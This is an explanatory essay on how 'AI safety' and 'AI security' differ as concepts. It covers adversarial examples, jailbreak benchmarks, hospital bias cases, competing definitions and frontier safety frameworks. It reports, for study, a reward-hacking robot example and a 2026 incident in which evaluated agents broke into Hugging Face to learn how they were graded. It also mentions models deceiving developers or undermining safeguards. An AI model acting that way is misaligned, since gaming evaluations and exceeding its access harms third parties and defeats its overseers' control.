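# From AI security to AI safety: how concern widened from protecting systems to protecting people, rights and society

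## Two research traditions and their vocabularies

AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its operation against deliberate attack. AI safety has a less settled meaning. Some researchers use the term for preventing catastrophe from very capable AI, such as a system that escapes human control. Others use it for preventing any harm that AI systems cause, including discrimination and breaches of people's rights. The two ideas developed among groups with different concerns, and the broader use of "safety" is still disputed.

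A hospital algorithm shows why the choice of word matters. Many large US health systems use software to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives extra attention to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software gave each patient a risk score and automatically selected those in the 97th percentile or above. At that score, Black patients had on average 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the research. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the people selected automatically. The researchers calculated that this figure would have been 46.5 percent without the bias.

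The fault arose without an attacker, and securing the system against intruders would not have changed its scores. The algorithm predicted future health-care costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but cost was a poor proxy for illness because Black patients receive less treatment and so cost less than white patients who are just as sick. The researchers studied one algorithm at one medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, but the manufacturer then confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Changing the prediction target to one that combined costs with chronic conditions cut the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

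In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give the example of medical AI that withstands data breaches but still does harm through bias. They would call such a system secure but unsafe. Others would call it unfair or unlawful, without describing the problem as one of safety.

### Computer security and attacks on learning systems

Computer security is much older than either AI term. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described how to guard stored information against people with no right to use or change it. The paper identifies three kinds of violation, in which someone releases information without permission, alters it without permission, or denies its use to others. Security engineers still work to the three corresponding goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most of the paper's design principles went into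 the US Defense Department's 1985 standard for computer security, as Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts.

For an AI system, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot extract the training data or steal the model. Availability means that the service keeps running for the people entitled to use it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system's data or behaviour without authority. Newcomers are most likely to misunderstand this last term, because it does not refer to honesty or fairness. A system that has discriminated since its first day still has integrity in this sense if it remains as its builders left it.

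Machine learning gave attackers a new target. A learning system derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, so anyone who can supply examples can alter the rules. Spam filters were an early target, and by 2004 researchers had shown that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple filter while leaving the message readable.

Two years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, offered a general scheme for classifying attacks on machine learning. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They asked whether the attacker corrupts the training or probes the finished system, and whether the attacker wants one particular intrusion to pass or any intrusion at all. They also asked which security goal fails.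 In an integrity attack, intrusions pass as normal. In an availability attack, the detector makes so many errors of every kind that it becomes useless. An attacker might train it to reject legitimate web connections until the administrator switches it off.

Among their proposed defences (they called this part speculative) was regularisation, a standard statistical technique. The system picks the rule $f$ that minimises

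$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda J(f)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on each training example, $J$ penalises complicated rules, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large $\lambda$ leaves an attacker less room to bend the rule with poisoned examples. It also leaves honest data less influence, so protection has a price in flexibility.

The discovery that made the subject famous came in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier fail. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier $f$ gives the wrong answer:

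$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only ensures that the result is a valid image of $m$ pixel values. The altered images were named adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of them "ostrich", though the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise did far less damage. Handwritten digits so noisy that people could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, but a network got none right when the digits had been altered specifically to fool it. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker might not need access to the system under attack.

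Szegedy and colleagues presented this weakness as a puzzle about how neural networks generalise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) largely did the same in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which traced the weakness to the networks' linear nature and gave a fast way to produce images that exploit it. But a method that reliably makes a classifier fail is also an attack, and security researchers took it up as one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, provides the current official vocabulary for these attacks. Its title page lists authors from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the U.K. AI Security Institute, which suggests that the labels "safety" and "security" are now a poor guide to the work done under them.

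### The separate origin of AI safety

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom held that its possible outcomes, good or bad, are so extreme that research on keeping it beneficial has to come first. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. In both arguments, the danger comes from the system's own goals rather than from an attacker.

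The central term in AI safety is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes alignment as the field's initial focus and dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s. The AI safety community was small and close-knit. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that the community had roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

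Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, credit Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI Safety" in 2010, as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". That paper is the only source for the attribution. It
acknowledges that others may have used the term informally, and it cites a 1995 paper with "Safe AI" in its title. Earlier writers mostly used the terms "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI".

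Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of past AI failures deliberately leaves out hacking, but it includes photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and a racially biased program for predicting reoffending. Discrimination was therefore already being discussed under the heading of AI safety in 2016. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mainly feared superintelligence. They treated such cases as warnings of much larger failures to come and showed little interest in them as injustices.

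The paper that gave the field a practical research programme appeared the same year. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set superintelligence aside as a needlessly speculative place to start and wrote about accidents, by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

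- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away.
- Safe exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office prove dangerous in a factory.

Later writers often cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the scope of AI safety, but its wording supports both a narrow and a broad definition. The introduction says that the authors "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" but will discuss another class of problem. A little further on, the paper describes reducing accident risk as what public discussion often calls "AI safety", which suggests a narrow definition. Yet near the end it lists privacy, fairness,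 security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", and says that some of this work overlaps with its own. The authors probably meant to limit the scope of the paper and left the limits of the field open.

The hospital algorithm's designers wanted to find sick patients, but they set cost as the objective and got harmful results they had not expected. By the paper's definition that is an accident of the most basic kind, caused by a wrong objective. It is also a clear case of a fairness problem, which the paper treats separately as the question of how to make sure that machine learning systems "don't discriminate". Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested the paper's scheme in a similar way, by matching three of its five problems with real cases and looking for what it missed. The scheme sorts failures by the point in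 the design process where something went wrong, so it covers the choice of cost as a target but has no obvious place for the reasons Black patients received less care to begin with.

Some people thought the name "AI safety" was too broad even for its original purpose. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) calls it misleading because it might also include self-driving cars, and proposes the narrower term "superintelligence safety". That term never replaced "AI safety". Much of the work that began with hypothetical superintelligence now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

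### AI ethics and human rights

AI ethics is the research community that studies fairness, accountability, privacy and discrimination in AI systems. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces its technical side to data-mining researchers who began to worry about bias in the 2000s. This technical work gained momentum from *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequality in software that US courts used in pretrial detention decisions. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into a conference, FAccT, which Andrus and colleagues date to 2017. Many AI ethics researchers take a sociotechnical view, treating the people, organisations and rules around a technology as part of the system they study.

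Human rights organisations applied an existing body of law to AI. Human rights are entitlements that every person has under international law and that states must respect and protect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) applied them to a Dutch tax authority model that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without it received higher risk scores. Amnesty called this racial profiling. The model was part of a larger scandal in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and Amnesty does not blame all of that on the software. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority 2.75 million euros over its handling of applicants' nationality data, and that the regulator's chairman spoke of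 a violation of "the right to non-discrimination". The complaint here is that a state broke its obligations, rather than that an engineer chose a bad objective.

### "Security" in a wide sense

In 2018, security was nearly the broader term and safety the narrower one. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, covered every practice meant to compromise the security "of individuals, groups, or a society". It divided the subject into three domains. Digital security included automated hacking, fake voices for impersonation and adversarial examples. Physical security included drone attacks and the deliberate crashing of autonomous vehicles. Political security included mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and doctored video, along with the damage these could do to truthful public debate in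 democracies.

People who argue for a wide meaning of safety now cite social harms such as loss of privacy and harm to democracy. Brundage and colleagues treated these as security problems, and described AI safety as an "adjacent" area concerned with unintended harm. They separated the two by intent. Their report covers a government that uses AI to repress its opponents, but not the hospital algorithm, because nobody meant it to discriminate. They mention algorithmic bias only as an unintentional problem that had already received more attention.

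Their subject was mostly misuse, the use of a working AI system by a person to do harm. Amodei and colleagues had separated this from security in a footnote two years before: a criminal who fools a face recognition system attacks the AI, while a criminal who trains a hacking program attacks other people with it. (Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt wrote for both publications, and Yampolskiy was also among the 26, so the two vocabularies did not belong to strangers.)

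### How the traditions met

AI security and AI safety are better described as two disciplines that "historically evolved separately", as Qi, Huang and colleagues put it in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), than as one field that turned into the other. Roytburg and Miller come close to saying that AI security began by adapting the concerns of AI safety to present-day systems, but Barreno and colleagues published on AI security ten years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. AI ethics and human rights work bring the number of disciplines to at least four, and the dispute is over which of the harms they study the word "safety" should cover.

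Roytburg and Miller measured one of the gaps. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and 5 percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the links between the two. However, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers in the set had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords, so many individuals work across the divide. Because the study counts a conference on secure machine learning among its safety and ethics venues, it cannot show how separate security researchers are from either group.

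Funding bodies also separated safety from security. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded that work under a separate programme. Other researchers treat security problems as part of AI safety, and some in the security community treat safety as part of security. Qi and colleagues worry that academics may call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these include protection against attack, and that officials who keep the two apart may then write rules that leave it out. Fairness could be left out in the same way, because an official who takes "AI safety" to mean preventing human extinction will not think about whether a hospital's risk scores are fair.

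## How safety differs from security

The commonest way to separate the two ideas is to ask whether anybody meant to cause the harm. Accidents then belong to safety and attacks to security. Lin and colleagues defend this intent test with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message $m$ over a noisy line that may garble it. So that Bob can notice, she attaches a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message:

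$$S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$$

Bob receives some message $m'$, calculates $\mathrm{CRC}(m')$ and compares it with $S$. A mismatch means that the line has damaged the message. But anyone can calculate a checksum, so it is no use against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and attaches a new checksum that fits. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob know:

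$$S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$$

Without the key, Eve cannot produce a code that matches her version. Bob would receive a wrong message in either case, yet the defence that works depends on whether noise or a person changed it. (The example is a little kinder to the intent test than it should be. An authentication code also catches accidental changes, so the security tool does much of the safety tool's work.)

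Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and so preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability. They say a security problem requires an asset worth attacking, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

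Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security do not cover every harm involving AI. If someone deliberately causes harm with a system that nobody has attacked, the definition of safety excludes the harm because it is intended, and the definition of security excludes it because the system's data, algorithms and operations are intact. Lin and colleagues cover some of these cases by counting it as an attack when a user forces a model past its safety filters. The 2025 International AI Safety Report instead places all malicious use under safety. Lin and colleagues accept that usage for public discussion but find it too loose for research.

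Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues point out that some people feed hostile inputs to AI systems out of curiosity or for fun, citing the 2016 failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Tay's failure could count as an attack or an accident, depending on how one judges its users' intent.

### Harm by the system and harm to the system

Another test is the direction of the harm. Safety means that the system does not harm the world around it, and security means that the world does not harm the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes this test from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby and recommends it as a simple guide, though not as a complete definition. Qi and colleagues apply it to AI. Their examples of safety problems include a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, a model that perpetuates bias and an AI system that escapes human control. Their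 security problems include poisoned training data and the theft of private training records.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, combined the direction test with the intent test. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. They used the framework to compare what engineers meant by "safety" and "security" in power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors.

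The two tests give the same result in some cases and different results in others. A triage program that misreads a chart harms a patient by accident, which is a safety problem under both tests. A thief who copies the program harms the system on purpose, which is a security problem under both. The results differ for a flood that destroys the hospital's servers, which is an accident but harms the system, and for a person who uses the program to plan a poisoning, which is deliberate but harms somebody outside the system. This last case is misuse, and it causes much of the confusion over the two words.

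The direction test helps with a long-running argument about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its own restrictions. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making advice it produces is naive and impractical, so nobody is in danger. Qi and colleagues reply that the restrictions are a property of the system, and that an outsider who can break them has found a security failure even if the advice is worthless. By the direction test both sides can be right, because the critics are talking about harm from the system to people, while Qi and colleagues are talking about harm to the system. Qi and colleagues think the security failure deserves study now, since later models are likely to give better advice.

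But harm to a system and harm from it often follow one another. In Zhao's example, a cyberattack disables a train's brakes, harming first the system and then the passengers. Safety features, such as an emergency maintenance password, can also create openings for attack. Whether a harm falls on the system or on people outside it also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a hospital's patient records are part of its AI system, a leak harms the system. It also harms the patients, who are outside the system unless one takes the sociotechnical view and counts them as part of it.

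### Who sets the standard

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, compares safety and security by the standard used to judge a system under each, rather than by motives or directions. The comparison starts with ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in technical standards, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and how much is tolerable depends on society's current values. Designers must also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour.

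Singhal draws on the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who in 1952 defined security objectively as the absence of threats to acquired values, and subjectively as the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. A person can therefore feel secure without being secure. Computer scientists often use a more mechanical definition, in which a policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach occurs whenever the system enters an unauthorised state.

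Singhal draws three contrasts from these definitions:

- Reference: society's tolerance of risk is the measure of safety, while the measure of security is a policy that the system's owner writes.
- Scope: safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it, while security mechanisms guard a boundary that the policy draws, often around a single component.
- End state: safety work can stop, at least for a time, once the remaining risk is tolerable. Security work against an adversary who adapts has no such resting place, only criteria that the owner chooses.

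A gun in a safe that only its owner can open is secure. Singhal would call a society safe if its people do not shoot at one another, which depends more on laws, training and social norms than on locks.

Singhal presents these as analytical contrasts and admits that engineers can secure a whole system. The standards used to judge security and safety also differ less than they seem to, because public authorities sometimes set security requirements. Qi and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to ensure that medical device makers considered cybersecurity, although a framework for managing safety risks already existed. A 2022 law then required them to consider it. An insecure heart monitor in the United States may now fail to meet a public standard as well as its owner's.

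### Six failures of a hospital assistant

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to rank arriving patients by urgency and advise staff on treatment. The table illustrates the differences by classifying six things that could go wrong with the assistant.

| Failure | Intent test | Direction test | Reference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | Security | Security | Security |
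| An outsider plants false records in the training data | Security | Security, then safety once patients get bad advice | Security, and also safety if the risk to patients is intolerable |
| The assistant recommends a wrong dose by mistake | Safety | Safety | Safety, if such errors are too frequent or too serious to tolerate |
| A user extracts dangerous instructions from the assistant | Security | Both | Both |
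| The assistant gives worse advice for one ethnic group | Safety, if nobody intended it | Safety | Safety, if society refuses to tolerate the difference |
| A manager lawfully uses the assistant to deny people care | Neither | Safety | Safety, if society refuses to tolerate it; otherwise neither |

The tests all give the same result only for the stolen weights. Their results for the wrong dose are nearly the same, but only under the reference test can a hospital make an occasional error and still be safe, because Guide 51 requires risk to be tolerable and no standard could require perfection.

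The three tests diverge more on misuse. Under the intent test, a user who extracts dangerous instructions from the assistant has attacked it, so the matter is one of security. Under the direction test, it concerns both security and safety, because the user has harmed the system by breaking its restrictions and may harm other people with its output. The reference test also gives both answers. The user has broken the hospital's policy, but the hospital could have foreseen that somebody would try, so under Guide 51 the attempt is part of its safety problem too. A hospital that left misuse entirely to its security staff would be following the intent test, and might never ask how much damage the instructions could do.

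Bias shows a worse fault in the intent test. Two assistants might give equally poor advice to the same ethnic group, one because its designers chose a careless measure of need, as in the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness, and the other because its designers wanted that result. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, only the careless one is unsafe, since the other harms people intentionally, and neither has been attacked. Yet the harm to patients is the same in both cases. The direction test avoids this problem, provided that worse advice counts as harm. The reference test may protect minorities badly because it depends on public attitudes, and societies have tolerated a great deal of discrimination.

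Lawful denial of care is even harder to classify. Nobody has attacked the assistant, it works as its owner wishes, and the law permits the result. Whether the denial is a safety failure depends on which setbacks count as harm and who decides, and no test for distinguishing safety from security can settle that.

### Leveson's case against the intent test

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks that whether harm is intentional hardly matters for preventing it. She defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, which may include death, injury, pollution, broken equipment, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. Security is part of safety under this definition because it covers losses from any cause, including attacks.

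She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For an aircraft, flying too close to a mountain is a hazard, but the mountain itself is not. Designers can't remove the mountain, but they can influence how the aircraft flies. She considers a hazard basically the same as what security engineers call a vulnerability.

Her main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The loss was the damage, and the hazard was that the centrifuges spun too fast. According to her analysis, the control system received a false reading of their speed and sent a command to speed them up when they were already at the maximum. Attackers had arranged the false reading, but a broken sensor could have produced one too. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected the centrifuges in both cases,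 and the engineer fitting it would not have needed to know who might attack or why.

Leveson analyses other systems in the same order. She begins with the losses, works back to the hazards and the commands that could bring them about, and only then looks for causes. If an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage on landing, the cause might be a wet runway that keeps the wheels from turning fast enough to register touchdown, or an adversary who fakes the signal. Including security only adds causes at the last step. Leveson reports that her approach has done better than traditional methods in about a hundred comparisons, though she developed the approach herself.

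The hospital could use a limiter too. A drug pump that cannot exceed a set dose protects patients from both an honest error and a poisoned model. But there is no obvious limiter for the stolen weights, or for advice that is slightly worse for one group across thousands of cases. Her definition removes the disagreements in the table, since all six failures are safety failures if the stakeholders list the right losses. The difficulty is then deciding who the stakeholders are. If the hospital and the manufacturer write the list on their own, they may leave out worse advice for a minority.

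### Average cases and worst cases

Qi and colleagues argue for keeping both safety and security as ideas because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, looks for the moment to do the most damage. Accidents tend to follow stable patterns, so engineers can estimate their probability from enough past data. Attackers change their methods and aim at the weakest point. A fault that occurs once in a million ordinary uses may occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

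The difference appears in the mathematics of training a model. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, let $x$ be an input with correct answer $y$, and let $\ell$ measure the error. To reduce accidents, developers minimise the average error over the cases $D$ that they expect:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

To resist attack, they assume that an adversary will choose the most damaging change $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$, and they minimise the error that remains:

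$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

A model that performs well under ordinary conditions can still do terribly under attack. Security researchers largely write off a defence once a single attack gets past it, but the same defence may still prevent many accidents. Qi and colleagues cite an image-recognition defence that still helped against ordinary distortions after attackers had beaten it. A hospital that thought only about attackers might discard such a defence.

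AI developers probably neglect security more often than safety. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's language models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, with none of the five referring to attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, but these fit their complaint that such reports seldom systematically examine vulnerability to attack.

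The law may also treat safety and security differently. Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky, but suggest that a US company that fitted no safeguards could be liable for harm its model caused. If the company followed best practice and users broke through its safeguards, a court might find that it had not caused the harm. The researchers want anyone who manages AI risk to state both objectives openly, but do not argue that everyone must adopt one set of definitions.

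### Measuring the two separately

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has measured how much a model's safety in ordinary use can differ from its security against attack. Its AILuminate tests score a model by the percentage of its answers that do not break a set of safety rules. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a draft test that scores models in ordinary conditions and again under attack, using the same rules and automated judge. The difference between the scores is called the "resilience gap". The average score fell under attack by 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models, and by 25.27 points across five models that also accept images.

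In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 29 of the 39 text models dropped one safety grade under attack, six dropped two and four kept their grade. No model scored above "Good" under attack. Of the three that had earned "Very Good" in ordinary conditions, two fell to "Good" and one to "Fair". Models with the same ordinary safety grade can therefore differ in how well they resist attack, and a buyer who sees only that grade cannot tell which are more resistant.

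The existence of the gap is more certain than its exact size. MLCommons gives the automated judge a false-safe rate of 17.1 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7 percent, and considers it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. If those errors are equally common in both conditions, they distort the size of the gap but not its direction. The draft test also used only single exchanges in English. Security can also be measured in other ways, such as by the attacker's costs. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to defeat the safeguards of the weakest of four models, and put the likely cost for the two strongest at over $14,000.

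The AILuminate comparison is narrower than the distinction between safety and security that it illustrates. Both scores count harmful answers, so the comparison would miss stolen weights, or a model that gives one group of patients worse advice in polite language. Like the intent test, it separates ordinary use from attack, but it does not apply the other tests.

### Languages with one word for both

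English has separate words for safety and security, but German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and French *sécurité* each cover both. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, says the double meaning of *sécurité* confuses even well-informed readers. French engineers sometimes add a second word to distinguish the two, using *sécurité innocuité* (harmlessness) for safety and *sécurité confidentialité* for security.

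Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Zhao argues that this causes practical trouble for engineers. "Safety-security co-assurance", the practice of checking the two properties together, repeats the same word in Chinese. Zhao describes a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could invalidate that argument by installing a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and forget to ask how the car verifies its updates.

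Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word for guarding people and institutions, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official names. Zhao concedes that established usage is the strongest objection, but hopes the new term will spread through papers and textbooks if it proves useful. Like Leveson, Zhao wants engineers to analyse safety and security together, but they disagree about whether separate words help. Leveson would include security in a broad idea of safety, while Zhao thinks people must be able to name two things before they can study how one affects the other.

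Diplomats have met the same problem. Qi and colleagues describe how the United States considered sharing nuclear technology that would reduce risks in other countries. Safety technology was often easier to share, because security information could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. Sharing it required a clear distinction between the two, especially in translation, since Russian *bezopasnost* covers both as well. Qi and colleagues fear confusion between academics and officials, and they expect it to arise between governments too in negotiations over "AI safety".

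### Do frontier safety frameworks deliver safety?

Singhal applies the reference test to the frontier safety frameworks that most leading developers of frontier models publish, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards that follow. Singhal concludes that these frameworks provide security, although they are described as safety. The developer writes the thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so the reference is the owner's policy. The frameworks mostly cover the model and the barriers around it. A model that deceives its developer or undermines its safeguards has entered an unauthorised state, much as an intruder does. None of this shows that society would accept the risk from the model, its users and the institutions around it.

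Singhal worries about false reassurance, which is security in Wolfers's subjective sense. A company may follow its framework fully while people use its model in ways that do serious harm. Better boundaries would not be enough, because nobody can foresee every situation in which a model will act, and each new safeguard makes the system more complicated.

There are good objections to this argument, some of which Singhal raises. Restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower the risk to people, whatever the restriction is called. Singhal considers the strongest objection to be that the frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and the harm that remains, and assign responsibility within the company. Singhal answers that the developer still chooses which risks to consider and how much risk is tolerable. Singhal's claim is about what the word "safety" means, and it leaves open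 how well the safeguards work.

Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), an opinion article by Lisa Thee of the Global Council for Responsible AI, treats the resemblance to security as an advantage. Thee argues that cybersecurity has shown how to make rules enforceable by defining the lines a system must not cross, testing them, and proving compliance. A statement that risk is "tolerable to society" is much harder to test. Singhal's complaint about who sets the standard would also be much weaker if a public body drew the lines and outsiders did the testing. The complaint about scope would remain, because a hospital assistant could pass every test of its boundaries and still help a manager deny people care.

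### The dispute between the two professions

In October 2026, TIME magazine reported that the AI safety and cybersecurity professions were in open conflict over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe (Booth, 2026, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*).

A series of incidents that year had sharpened the disagreement. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis of alignment that would worsen as agents became more capable and learned to reason covertly, while cybersecurity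 practitioners largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

The tests explain some of this. By the intent test, OpenAI had a safety failure, because no human adversary told the agents to break in. Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems, and it made little difference to its staff that the intruder was another company's software. By the direction test, the break-in was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face.

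Some of the dispute is about influence and policy rather than definitions. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that cybersecurity was left out of a September briefing for US senators on the dangers of AI. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argued that limiting models' hacking abilities makes people less safe, because defenders need the best tools and attackers can turn to freely downloadable models that are only months behind. That argument depends on defenders adopting the tools faster than attackers do. Saxe's evidence is that AI that could deceive people had been available for several years, but attackers had not yet transformed their operations with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not hold for newer models, because models' abilities have been changing quickly.

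Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the security practitioners and the safety researchers. They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also think companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they do not believe thirty-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents, and they join the safety researchers in calling for urgent technical and policy measures. They would put additional money into AI control, which restricts what agents can do even when their goals are wrong, before alignment. They admit that in earlier work they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and that they trusted companies too readily to take basic precautions.

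## From physical injury to social harm: what counts as harm

People who argue for a broad meaning of AI safety usually want two changes. They want discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological harm and damage to institutions to count as harms, along with injury and broken equipment. They also want analysts to examine the people and organisations around a model as well as the model itself. Many writers ask for both changes, but it is possible to accept either one and reject the other.

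Two fatal car crashes show why it is worth studying the larger system around the software, even when the harm is physical injury. Raji and Dobbe discuss both in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky, and in 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona failed to identify a woman crossing outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe think these faults explain little, because both companies were in effect testing on public roads and could expect their software to fail. The human safeguards failed too. Uber's operator was looking at a phone, and managers who could have checked on operators rarely did. Tesla's method of monitoring drivers did not keep them attentive.

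Raji and Dobbe say that investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, quote the same investigation's finding that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. They treat the company's culture as a factor that raised the risk. On both accounts, an engineer who studied only the software would have missed much of what went wrong.

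A developer can also add social harms to the list of harms it tests for and still examine only the model. For example, a test that counts how often a language model calls nurses "she" and engineers "he" measures a social harm, but it doesn't examine what happens to the people who use the model or are affected by its decisions.

### A longer list of harms

Safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and power plants, has traditionally covered harm to human health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take this as a baseline and argue that "safety" has since expanded sideways to new kinds of harm, such as bias in hiring software, and downwards to milder ones, such as low mood after using a chatbot. They count human extinction caused by a superintelligent AI as a sideways expansion too. By that measure,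 researchers who use "AI safety" in its narrow meaning have also gone beyond the engineering tradition.

Several groups have tried to write the full list out. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, summarise an influential scheme by Renee Shelby and colleagues with five types of harm:

- Representational harm reinforces the low standing of a social group, for example through stereotypes.
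- Allocative harm withholds opportunities, resources or information from a marginalised group.
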